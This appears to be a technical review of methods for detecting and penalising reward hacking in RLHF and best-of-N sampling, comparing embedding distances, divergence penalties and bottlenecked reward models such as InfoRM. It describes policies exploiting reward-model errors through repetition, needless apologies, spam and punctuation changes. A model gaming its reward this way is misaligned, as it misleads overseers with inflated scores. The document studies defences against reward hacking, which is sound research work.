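In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty for distance from policy samples in best-of-N sampling. The penalty is a predictor's error in estimating the hidden state of a frozen reward model. The method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states where such a predictor does badly.

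The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. The reference set contained at most 5,000 examples of the policy's answers to training questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. No one labelled these answers or checked whether they were correct. The policy then generated up to 512 answers to each test question, and one was selected by the reward, by the penalty alone, or by a weighted mix of the two. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

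The same predictor, trained only on GSM8K, was also used for two other benchmarks: MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
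| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large N, and adding the reward to the penalty improved accuracy by less than a point at N = 512. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward made the results worse.

Final accuracy on GSM8K varied with the weight on the penalty. It was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8, and 79.8% with the penalty alone. The appendix gives the weight for the main experiments as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, but only 0.8 is consistent with the main GSM8K results.

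Yu and colleagues justify the reference set as an efficient stand-in for the reward model's training data, which is doubtful for this pair of models. The OpenAssistant work is from 2023 and the Llama 3 models are from 2024, so this policy can't have written the responses on which the reward model was first trained. The penalty measures how far an answer is from what the policy usually writes, but we don't know whether the reward model in this experiment learned anything from similar answers.

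#### The theorem uses a different reference set

The paper also proves that the penalty helps in a simplified model, and this proof is more relevant to the preference-data question than the experiment is. In the model, embeddings of the policy's responses follow a normal distribution in d dimensions. The learned reward is correct on a smaller subspace V but may be wrong in directions perpendicular to V. Let q be the standard deviation of the reward error divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N then obtains a fraction 1/√(1 + q²) of the best possible true reward, which is 71% for q = 1 and 32% for q = 3. With a suitable penalty on distance from V, the shortfall stays bounded as N grows, so the fraction approaches 100%.

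The predictor's error measures distance from V only if all of its training text lies inside V, where the reward model is right. But the policy's samples can lie outside V. In the linear version of the model, a predictor trained on samples that cover all d dimensions would match its target on every response, so its error would be zero and the penalty would have no effect. The theorem therefore supports a reference set of text that the reward model scores accurately, whereas the experiment used unfiltered policy samples.

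The simplified model also doesn't reproduce the failure in the experiments. In the model, ordinary best-of-N improves more slowly than it should, but it never gets worse as N grows.

### What the penalty measured on BIG-Bench Hard

Choosing the answer with the lowest penalty, without using the reward, reached 22.1% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, which is surprising because the penalty is meant only to correct the reward. The reward model's best accuracy over all N was 17.3%. Because that maximum includes N = 1, where there is nothing to select, a single random answer was correct at most 17.3% of the time in those runs. The penalty alone did better than random selection, so it was acting as a measure of quality.

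The likely reason is format. The prompt shown in the paper asks for a step-by-step solution that ends with the numerical answer after four hash signs. In one case study, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without this marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues explain that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer but not all use the required format, so the penalty at least filters out the badly formatted ones.

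A predictor trained on GSM8K answers could recognise this format in any subject, which would explain why it still worked outside mathematics. It might also favour answers that are complete, concise or free of garbled text, and such answers may be correct more often. The paper compares the penalty with several other sampling methods, but not with a plain format filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain a filter would provide.

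The result also doesn't show that the penalty identified where the reward was wrong. If the penalty had identified these errors well on BIG-Bench Hard, subtracting it should have left some useful information in the reward. But adding the reward to the penalty halved the accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. A developer would have done best to ignore the reward model on these tasks. A score based on preference data might have indicated this by placing every answer far from the labelled examples, but only for the task as a whole.

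All 512 answers to each question were sampled from the reference policy. The fall from 17.3% to 1.7% therefore shows that the reward model's scores can be badly wrong even for text that the reference policy does produce, though rarely. On tasks where the labels are uninformative, staying near the reference policy does not prevent these errors.

The MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard results show that, for this score, a reference set from one source of prompts can work on others. But the paper varies only the test questions, not the predictor's training set. Yu and colleagues suggest that the prompts used to train the reward model would be the ideal source, but do not test them.

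### Three methods without embeddings

Other methods also restrict a policy to familiar responses, but they use probabilities instead of distances. One is based on the preference data and two on the reference policy.

#### Support in the preference data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which keeps the reward model's original language-model head and trains it to predict the next token in the preference dataset. A token counts as supported if this head gives it a probability above 0.0001. During reinforcement learning, BSPO assigns a very low value to any response containing an unsupported token and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

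The threshold needs care because a single unsupported token counts against the whole response. If the head wrongly rejects one token in 1,000, about 26% of good 300-token responses will contain at least one rejected token. In the paper's tests, thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ led to slower improvement.

The closest comparison of the two reference sets is between BSPO and an ordinary KL penalty, which measures departure from the initial policy. At several penalty strengths, the KL method overoptimised at KL divergences where BSPO's gold reward was still rising. The paper concludes that the region near the initial policy is not the same as the region where the reward model is reliable. With GPT-4o as the judge, the final BSPO policy won 61.5% of comparisons against the initial model, and PPO without a KL penalty won 46.8%.

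This supports using the preference data as the reference set, but BSPO and the KL penalty also differ in other ways. BSPO applies a threshold to each token and changes the value function, while the KL penalty grows gradually and changes the reward. It would be fairer to compare BSPO with a next-token threshold based on the initial policy.

#### Chi-squared divergence from the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The method assumes that the learned reward (the "proxy") has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on those responses.

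The reason for the penalty takes only a few steps. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of the remainder above √χ². Therefore

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²] / ρ.

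In the original units, the penalty per unit of divergence is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the same strength. A weaker correlation increases the penalty and so keeps the policy closer to the reference.

This guarantee weakens quickly as N grows in best-of-N, where χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) if there are no ties. With normally distributed rewards and ρ = 0.8, the guaranteed true gain is 0.44 standard deviations at N = 4 and 0.19 at N = 16, and the bound is negative by N = 32. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the actual gain at N = 32 would be about 1.66 standard deviations. The bound is lower because it allows for the worst possible remainder.

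The labels affect this method only through ρ. If people label thousands of spam responses that the reference policy almost never writes, the reward model improves on spam, but ρ hardly changes, so neither does the penalty on spam.

*Correlated Proxies* estimates the divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. It applies the penalty to the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In every environment tested, training with this penalty gave better true reward than training without it. Penalising only the distribution of actions was hard to tune in some environments. For single responses to fixed prompts, the two penalties are nearly the same if the whole response is treated as one action. They can differ in conversations, where earlier answers affect later prompts.

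#### Pessimism at inference time

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a similar idea to sampling, without training the policy. Yu and colleagues describe its method as using rejection sampling to select high-reward responses while limiting the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The method assumes that the reward model has a small average squared error on the base policy's responses. It treats the base policy as a black box except for its coverage, which is roughly how much probability the policy gives to good responses.

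The same inequality gives a bound that grows with the χ² divergence of the selected distribution from the base policy. If the root-mean-square reward error is ε under the base policy, the average absolute error after selection is at most ε√(1 + χ²). For ordinary best-of-N, this limit is 1.5ε at N = 4 and 16ε at N = 512.

Yu and colleagues say that the method prevents the decline at large N but is too conservative, because it treats all departures from the base policy alike, whether or not the reward model scores them incorrectly. They describe the method in one passage as keeping selected responses close to the reward model's training data, and in another as keeping them close to the base policy. These are the same only if the base policy generated the training data.

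No experiment with these methods or the predictor changes only the reference set. Zhang and colleagues compare AdvPO with and without reference responses, but their comparison removes the references instead of replacing them.

### Which labelled responses to include

If the question is what the reward model was taught, the reference set should contain every response it was trained on, both chosen and rejected. Distance to the chosen responses alone measures whether a response resembles those that people preferred, which the reward model is already meant to measure. Leaving out the rejected responses also discards half of each comparison, so difference vectors can't be computed.

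Including rejected spam brings back the problem of separate clusters, though. Suppose 90% of the reference set has an average repetition of 0 and 10% has an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The overall mean is 1 and the overall standard deviation is 3.16. A new response at 5, unlike anything in the set, is 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, while ordinary labelled spam at 10 is 2.8 away. A k-nearest-neighbour score would correctly give the spam the smaller distance, provided the set has at least k examples of it.

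Whether the response at 5 needs a warning depends on the reward model. If the reward is linear in repetition, comparisons between responses at 0 and 10 also determine the reward at 5. Otherwise, the reward may be unreliable in the middle of the range.

Pooling responses from several source models hides drift, just as pooling across prompts does. If the source means are −6, 0 and 6, with a standard deviation of 1 within each source, a policy that drifts from 6 to 9 raises its pooled distance only from 1.2 to 1.8. Fitting a separate mean for each source model and measuring distance to the nearest one would show a rise from 0 to 3, but the developer must know which model wrote each response.

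When preference labels come from several rounds, the rounds included in the reference set should depend on how the reward model was trained. If the developer retrained it from scratch on all rounds, the set should include them all. If the developer only fine-tuned an existing reward model on the latest round, the model may have partly forgotten the earlier ones, and including them would then make responses look more familiar than they are. Scoring the old labelled pairs with the current reward model would reveal this forgetting.

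### When to move the reference set

A reference set of labelled data should change when the reward model does. After collecting new labels and retraining the reward model, the developer adds the newly labelled responses to the set and, if the reward model is the encoder, embeds the whole set again. If only the policy has changed, the set should stay the same.

The most damaging mistake is to add the policy's latest responses to the reference set without labelling them. Suppose the policy has learned to produce spam that the reward model overrates. Once the set contains thousands of these responses, the distance from new spam to the set falls almost to zero, but the reward model still overrates the spam by as much as before.

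A reference set of policy samples can either stay fixed or move with the policy. If the policy drifts by 1 unit per round in the same direction, after ten rounds it is 10 units from the original samples but only 1 unit from the previous round's. A moving reference therefore detects sudden changes but misses gradual drift. It is easier to justify when the reward model is also refitted to the current policy each round, as in Ackermann and colleagues' method, which measures its KL penalty from the latest policy. But the refitting reuses old labels, so it adds no information about kinds of response that nobody has compared.

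The original samples take little space to store, so a developer who updates the reference set can also keep the original one. A small distance from the latest samples and a growing distance from the originals indicate steady drift. Distance from the labelled data then helps show whether the policy has drifted towards responses that people have judged or away from them.

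## The reward model's own features or a separate encoder

The encoder that turns the reference set and new responses into vectors could be the reward model itself, the language model it was fine-tuned from, or an unrelated embedding model. The reward model's own vectors contain all the information that determines the score, but they may omit information relevant to a response's quality. A separate encoder may retain more about the text, but its distances need not be related to the score.

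### What the last layer guarantees

Let a and b be two responses to the same prompt, with last-layer embeddings e(a) and e(b). Since the score is r = w · e,

|r(a) − r(b)| = |w · (e(a) − e(b))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖e(a) − e(b)‖.

This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning the score can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance. If ‖w‖ = 5 and two embeddings are 0.01 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.05. Embeddings at zero distance have equal scores, but so do distant embeddings whose difference is perpendicular to w.

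The same inequality has a useful consequence for Mahalanobis distance. Let r̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the reference set. Then the Mahalanobis distance of a from that set is at least

|r(a) − r̄| / s.

A response whose reward is 8 standard deviations above the reference average therefore has a distance of at least 8. Any response with an extreme reward must have an unusual last-layer embedding, whether it is overoptimised or good enough to deserve that reward, so a distance in this space partly measures the reward a second time.

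Equal scores do not imply equal quality. If r* is the true reward, the reward model's error on the gap between a and b is at least

|r*(a) − r*(b)| − ‖w‖ × ‖e(a) − e(b)‖.

With a true gap of 3 and the numbers above, the error is at least 2.95. As the two embeddings get closer, the reward model misses more of the true gap, and the distance between them becomes less informative about that gap.

### Feature collapse

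Feature collapse occurs when a network gives nearly the same embedding to texts that differ in some property, because separating them did not reduce the training loss. Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and two answers are identical except that one gives the correct year, 1937, and the other gives 1957. If the labellers never checked dates, they chose wrong dates about as often as right ones, and a reward model could discard the accuracy of the date without predicting the labels any worse. Both answers would then be equally close to the reference set, and no threshold on the distance could separate them.

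The preference loss permits this collapse but doesn't require it, because the loss is the same if the network keeps the date in a direction orthogonal to w. A reward model starts from a pretrained network and often trains for only one pass through the labels, so it may keep a lot of information that doesn't affect the reward.

If preference training collapses an axis of the embedding completely, no distance formula can recover it. The effect of a partial collapse depends on the formula. Suppose a false date moves the embedding by 4 standard deviations along some axis before preference training, and training then shrinks that axis by a factor of 1,000. The false date would now barely change a nearest-neighbour distance. Mahalanobis distance would still be 4, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. But developers often add a small constant to each variance to keep the covariance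 matrix stable. If the original standard deviation was 1 and the constant is 0.0001, the Mahalanobis distance drops from 4 to about 0.4.

### The opposite failure

A general embedding model fails in different ways. Developers often train such models for search, where texts on the same subject should be close together. A good answer about tax law would then be far from a reference set of cooking answers, and a correct answer in a table might be far from the same answer in prose. Neither difference makes the answer worse. If the reward model handles both well, the large distance is a false warning, and penalizing it would push the policy away from acceptable formats.

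The general encoder can also miss changes that strongly affect the reward. Missing punctuation, which some of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks exploited, matters little for search, so an encoder trained for search might place a response with missing punctuation close to its ordinary version even if their rewards were far apart. The Lipschitz bound does not rule this out, because it applies only to the space from which the reward model computes its score.

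The untuned base model, the checkpoint from before preference training, lies between these two. Predicting the next token requires information about topic, format, style and many facts, so its vectors should retain more than a collapsed reward model's. It also shares an architecture and most of its learned features with the reward model, but it hasn't been trained on which differences people care about. In this invented example, each change moves the response a different distance in each of the three embeddings.

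| Change to an ordinary answer | Reward model | Encoder trained for search | Untuned base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds needless apologies, which the reward model overrates | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gives a false date | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Covers a new topic equally well | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the reward model flags only the apologies, the search encoder flags only the harmless change of topic, and the base model flags both. Lowering the base model's threshold to 0.4 would also flag the false date, but the harmless change of topic would still score higher than the false date.

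An encoder can also give two answers different vectors without showing which one is wrong. For example, it may separate 1937 from 1957, but both are ordinary years. The false answer is further from the reference set only if the encoder represents something about truth and the reference answers are mostly true.

### InfoRM: discarding information on purpose

If topic and format cause false warnings, one remedy is to train the reward model to discard them. Miao and colleagues do this with InfoRM, the compressed reward model mentioned earlier. It uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that rewards an internal representation for predicting the label and penalises it for retaining anything else about the input:

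maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

Here X is the text, Y the preference label and S the compressed representation. I(S; Y) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. The second term measures what S still contains about the text once the label is known, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that information.

Neither quantity is easy to compute, so training uses a bound. A layer on top of the language model turns each response into the mean μ and variance v of a normal distribution with 128 or 256 dimensions. The network draws a random vector from that distribution, and a small decoder converts the vector into a reward. The loss for a pair is the usual preference loss plus β times a cost for each of the two responses. Per dimension, the cost is

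½(μ² + v − 1 − log v).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and v = 1 for every text, which makes the dimension pure noise. Suppose instead that one dimension encodes the topic, with μ equal to 1 or −1 and v = 0.25. The penalty is then 0.82 per response, which at β = 0.1 adds 0.16 to the loss on a pair. This is substantial, since guessing the label at random gives a preference loss of only 0.69. The two responses share a topic, so the dimension does little to predict which one people chose, and training pushes it towards noise. Training would also remove the accuracy of dates from the representation if the labels didn't depend on it. InfoRM collapses features by design, on the assumption that the discarded ones don't matter.

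#### What the experiments found

The October 2025 version of the work extends an earlier conference paper to four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and fifteen datasets, including general instructions, safety prompts and factual questions. Miao and colleagues trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and optimised policies with PPO. On all fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were again far from the SFT responses.

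In a test with Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the rest. With Euclidean distance, the groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses. Hacked responses apparently deviate in directions along which SFT responses vary little, and only Mahalanobis distance gives those directions extra weight.

Penalizing this distance also improved the trained policies, as judged by GPT-4. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with the penalty won and lost for Llama3-8B.

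| InfoRM with distance penalty against | Helpfulness prompts, won–lost | Harmlessness prompts, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM alone | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |

The penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking late in training. It also outperformed the KL penalty by a large margin on helpfulness prompts, which suggests that a policy can change its wording a lot without moving far in the compressed space.

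Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM as a separate encoder. They embedded responses from policies trained against a standard reward model with InfoRM, and the outliers still appeared. In one experiment, they stopped training such a policy when the share of flagged responses rose. This improved the policy and gave better results than adding a KL penalty. The distance and the reward can therefore come from different networks.

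### Is the outlier pattern unique to InfoRM?

Miao and colleagues did not see the same pattern in a standard reward model, so they conclude that it is unique to InfoRM's compressed space and that their distance penalty applies only there. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the pattern exists in InfoRM.

For the standard reward model, the paper shows a two-dimensional plot instead of a distribution of Mahalanobis distances. The paper's other plots come from t-SNE, which arranges points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It doesn't preserve distances between clusters or the covariance that Mahalanobis distance depends on. Since Euclidean distance failed even in InfoRM's own space, a plot that ignores the covariance could easily hide a usable signal in the standard model.

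The number of dimensions is another possible explanation. InfoRM's space has 128 or 256, while the last layer of Llama2-7B has 4,096. Suppose a hacked response is 8 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the others. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, a test with a 1% threshold flags this response 93% of the time in 128 dimensions but only 5% of the time in 4,096. Ordinary variation in the other directions hides the large deviation, even if the larger network represents the hack just as clearly. A fairer test would project the standard model's vectors onto the 128 directions in which chosen and rejected responses differ most, then compute the same distance.

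GPT-4's labels limit the result in InfoRM's space as well. GPT-4 is prompted to look for severe repetition, refusals of harmless requests, and content that strays far from the question. All three are known problems in overoptimised policies and are easy to spot. A fluent answer with a false date isn't on the list, so GPT-4 would count it as normal. The experiments therefore test whether InfoRM places familiar kinds of hacking far from SFT responses, but they can't show whether it has collapsed differences that the prompt doesn't list.

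In one test relevant to factual accuracy, Miao and colleagues evaluated both kinds of reward model on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

| Language model | Standard reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 54.5% |

InfoRM was slightly to moderately better each time, so compression didn't make the reward less sensitive to truth on these questions. But both models often preferred a false answer, and neither score measures how far apart the embeddings of true and false answers are.

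The share of responses flagged also depends on further processing. Miao and colleagues apply a mapping meant to preserve local structure, which also makes hacked responses stand out more. They then keep only samples within a high-probability ellipsoid so that the data look closer to normally distributed. If this removes unusual but legitimate SFT responses from the reference set, the covariance shrinks and similar responses from the policy look more extreme than they should. If the filter drops 5% of the SFT responses and its boundary is also the warning threshold, about 5% of an unchanged policy's responses would be flagged instead of the intended 1%. A developer can check by measuring the flagged share on fresh, unfiltered SFT responses.

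#### Why the bottleneck helps the theory

Miao and colleagues derive their distance penalty from a worst-case argument like AdvPO's. The error bound requires the covariance of differences between chosen and rejected responses, but the penalty uses the covariance of single SFT responses. To replace the first with the second, they assume that the labelled responses are independent draws from the SFT distribution and that embeddings average to zero.

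Two responses to the same prompt aren't independent, because their embeddings share information about the prompt. Even if the SFT model generated both, the covariance of their difference is 2Σ_within, while the derivation uses 2(Σ_between + Σ_within). These agree only if Σ_between is close to zero. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 10 between prompts and 1 within them, they differ by a factor of 101. A bottleneck that removes the topic makes the replacement much more reasonable. With a standard reward model, a developer would have to subtract the mean embedding of other responses to the same prompt to get a similar effect.

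### Reward model features against random features

An embedding space can be useful without being compressed. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty score and Yu and colleagues' best-of-N penalty both worked with ordinary reward models that had no bottleneck.

Yu and colleagues tested directly whether the features matter. They replaced the predictor's target, the reward model's hidden state, with the output of a randomly initialised network, as in random network distillation (RND), the method theirs is based on. The table gives GSM8K accuracy when choosing among 512 answers.

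| Weight on the penalty | Target from the reward model | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 (penalty alone) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

At a weight of 0.8, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with random features. The 6.1-point difference is much larger than the confidence intervals in the main GSM8K results, which were at most 1.2 points either way. Random features achieved about 38% of the improvement over no penalty that the reward model's features did. But they never raised the best accuracy over all N above the plain reward model's 78.9%, while the reward model's features raised it to 82.1%.

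Randomness alone doesn't explain the poor result, because the penalty works in the same paper's theorem, which also uses a random target. In the theorem, however, the inputs to the random network are embeddings from a trained model. A wide random linear map roughly preserves distances between its inputs, so it keeps whatever structure they have. In the experiment, the random network processed the text directly, possibly with pretrained token vectors but without trained layers above them, so it had no learned way to represent, for example, whether an argument ends in a properly formatted answer.

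Yu and colleagues conclude that the target needs "semantic grounding" in the reward model's representations. Their experiment supports a need for trained features but doesn't show that those features have to come from preference training. The reward model is a version of DeBERTa, which already had trained features before preference training, but the experiment didn't test the original pretrained network or any general sentence encoder. The pretrained network might have matched the 81.0%, particularly since much of the penalty's benefit seems to come from recognising the answer format, which a pretrained network should be able to represent.

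The predictor's architecture also affects accuracy. When Yu and colleagues gave the predictor the same architecture as the target, it matched the features more closely than simpler predictors did (average error of 0.127, versus 0.242 to 0.281), but final accuracy was lower (78.4% to 80.2%, versus 81.3% to 82.2%). A predictor that is too capable also matches the target on unfamiliar text, which removes the signal, so a low training error does not reliably show that such a score will work.

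#### How both findings can hold

Miao and colleagues found standard reward model features unreliable, and Yu and colleagues found them useful, but their tests differ in ways that favour each result. Yu and colleagues used best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same question. Topic information in the features does little harm there, because anything the question adds to every candidate's penalty cancels out. Miao and colleagues compare responses to many prompts with one overall distribution, where variation between prompts can hide the hacked responses. InfoRM removes much of that variation during training, and Zhang and colleagues reduced it by averaging over a batch.

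The two tests also differ in their vectors and success criteria. Yu and colleagues use the hidden state after ten layers, before the network has finished reducing the text to a score, while a standard reward model's final vector is closer to the reward. They check whether the selected answer is correct, while the other test checks whether the most distant responses are hacked. A distance score can improve selection by removing badly formatted answers even if many of its outliers are harmless.

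A standard reward model's features may thus rank responses to one prompt well but fail as a global outlier test. This would explain the results without assuming that hacked responses have ordinary features in a standard reward model, but nobody has tested this explanation by applying both kinds of score to the same responses.

### Tuned and untuned features in text classification

Text classification researchers faced a similar choice earlier. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy et al., 2021) studied systems that sort user requests by intent and should reject requests that fit no known category. Fine-tuned networks with Mahalanobis distance detected such requests best, because fine-tuning grouped the known requests tightly and made the others easier to distinguish. In the earlier BERT results, plain Mahalanobis distance also detected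 unfamiliar requests much better after fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Is Fine-tuning Needed? Pre-trained Language Models Are Near Perfect for Out-of-Domain Detection*. Using distances alone, pretrained networks without fine-tuning detected a change of domain almost perfectly and outperformed fine-tuned versions. A pretrained network already separates, say, film reviews from news, and training on a narrow task can blur that separation.

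The kind of shift probably explains much of the disagreement. Unknown requests to a banking assistant look much like known ones, so detecting them requires the distinctions learned from the task. A change of domain, by contrast, alters vocabulary and style throughout the text. Overoptimised responses seem closer to the banking case, because they answer the same prompts as SFT responses in roughly the same style, at least until they degenerate. But a classifier learns several categories and groups texts around each, while a reward model learns only an ordering. Reward hacking also exploits distinctions that preference training got wrong, so the features learned in that training may be unreliable for detecting it.

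#### A linear domain detector on a frozen reward model

More recent work uses trained detectors instead of distances. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) add a second linear head to a frozen reward model. The head estimates the probability that a text x is unfamiliar as σ(u · φ(x)), where φ(x) is the network's vector for the text and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts only u, so the rewards stay the same. The researchers use Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model built on Llama2-7B-Chat, and take the familiar examples from the chat part of RewardBench.

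A larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, generates the unfamiliar examples, which are texts from other domains. For distant domains, it first writes a few samples, then uses them as examples for writing more, which increases variety. A developer needs only a small set of familiar text and no access to the reward model's original training data.

Feature collapse limits any such head, because two texts with the same φ(x) get the same probability whatever u is. If a linear head separates mathematics or code from chat, the frozen reward model must have retained information about the domain, but this is weak evidence that it retained the information needed to recognise a hacked chat answer. Because the head learns from examples, it may also find the separating direction even if an unlabelled distance would give that direction little weight.

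Performance depends heavily on how similar the unfamiliar text is to the familiar data. To classify toxic or harmful text, Abbas and colleagues instead trained a whole Llama-2 13B network with "unfamiliar" as a third category. The AUROCs are for a classifier whose familiar data covered one category of harm.

| Unfamiliar text | Energy score | Trained on synthetic examples | Trained on real examples |
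|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 91.8% | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Python problems | 94.5% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| One group of other harm categories | 65.9% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| Another group of other harm categories | 59.0% | 74.4% | 86.4% |

Synthetic examples were as good as real ones for maths and code, but clearly worse for text close to the familiar data. Policy drift usually begins with small changes to ordinary answers, which is the harder case. The comparison also leaves out embedding distances, so it doesn't show whether a trained head is better than the scores discussed here.

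Detecting a response's domain is a different task from detecting reward hacking. Abbas and colleagues suggest sending maths and code to different processing, and topic is the right thing to detect for that purpose. If the same head were used to penalise a policy's responses, it would mostly penalise changes of subject. A general encoder produces the same false alarm.

### Spectral normalisation

Instead of using a separate encoder, a developer can try to prevent feature collapse during training. Spectral normalisation, which Xu and colleagues use in SNGP-PM, limits the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, called its spectral norm. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies the matrix by c/norm.

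A limit on stretching would not by itself prevent collapse, since a matrix of zeros satisfies any limit. The protection comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Let the block compute h + g(h), and suppose that g stretches any difference by at most α, with α below 1. For two inputs h₁ and h₂, the distance between the outputs is then

at least (1 − α)‖h₁ − h₂‖ and at most (1 + α)‖h₁ − h₂‖.

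The block can't map two different inputs to the same output, because the output of g never changes enough between them to cancel their difference. At α = 0.1, inputs 10 apart produce outputs between 9 and 11 apart.

The guarantee weakens with depth. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with two residual blocks each. Even if every block had α = 0.1, the bound would allow the distance after 64 blocks to be anywhere from about 0.001 to 450 times the original, though the actual change may be much smaller. Attention also multiplies functions of the input by one another, so limiting its weight matrices doesn't limit how much it can stretch large inputs.

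The bound also applies to all of a text's token vectors together, not to each one separately. The two answers about the Golden Gate Bridge differ only at the year, so if the year isn't the last word, they end in the same token. That token starts with the same vector in both answers, so the starting distance is zero, and so is the lower limit proportional to it. A reward model that reads only the last token can therefore still map both answers to the same vector. Xu and colleagues also use a last-token vector, and their comparison with random routing doesn't isolate what spectral normalisation contributed.

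The method preserves distance in the input space, which may not be the right distance. A paraphrase of a correct answer can change most of the tokens and keep the meaning, while a wrong year changes only one or two. A network that preserved input distances would place the paraphrase further from the correct answer than the false answer is.

Keeping a frozen copy of the checkpoint from before preference training is simpler and leaves the reward model unchanged, but it requires a second forward pass. Comparing a response's distances in the two models is most informative when one is large and the other small. A response that is far from the reference set in the base model but near it in the reward model differs from the references in some way that the score hardly reflects. The difference may be a harmless new topic or a property that the reward model no longer distinguishes, and a person or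 a stronger judge has to decide which. A response that is near in the base model but far in the reward model differs little as text but a lot in the features used to compute the score. If its reward is also unusually high, the policy may have found a small change in the text that the reward model overrates.

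## Layer depth and token pooling

Any encoder produces many vectors for each text, but most distance scores need just one, so the developer has to pick a layer and a pooling rule. A 32-layer reward model, for example, computes 12,800 vectors for a 400-token response, one per token at each layer. Only one experiment below varies the layer of a reward model and checks how well the resulting distance works. Most of the other evidence comes from text classifiers, general language models and policies, and may not apply to reward models.

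### What a vector at one layer and token contains

The hidden state h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t after layer ℓ. At layer 0, it represents only the token itself. Each later layer adds to it using attention, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a small network that processes each token separately. In a left-to-right model, attention covers only the current token and earlier ones, so h(ℓ, t) can't depend on later tokens.

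The last token is therefore the only one whose vector can reflect the complete response. If an answer ends by admitting that its main figure was invented, that admission doesn't change the vectors of earlier tokens. Developers therefore usually read the reward from the last token, which is often an end-of-text marker. They read it at the last layer because attention has had the most chances by then to bring in information from the rest of the text. At layer 0, the end-of-text marker has the same vector after every response, so last-token distances there would all be zero.

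The preference loss also depends on the last layer only through this one vector. No head or later layer uses the last-layer vectors of earlier tokens, so training changes them only as a side effect of changing weights that all tokens share. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the outputs of standard reward models at intermediate tokens are largely incoherent and become meaningful only near the end-of-text token. An average over last-layer token vectors therefore consists mostly of vectors that training did not directly optimize.

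The same paper proposes a reward model that estimates, after each token, the expected final reward given the text so far. A jump in the estimate shows which token changed the prediction. The last-layer vectors of earlier tokens might be better suited to computing distances in such a model, but this is an extrapolation.

### For and against the last layer

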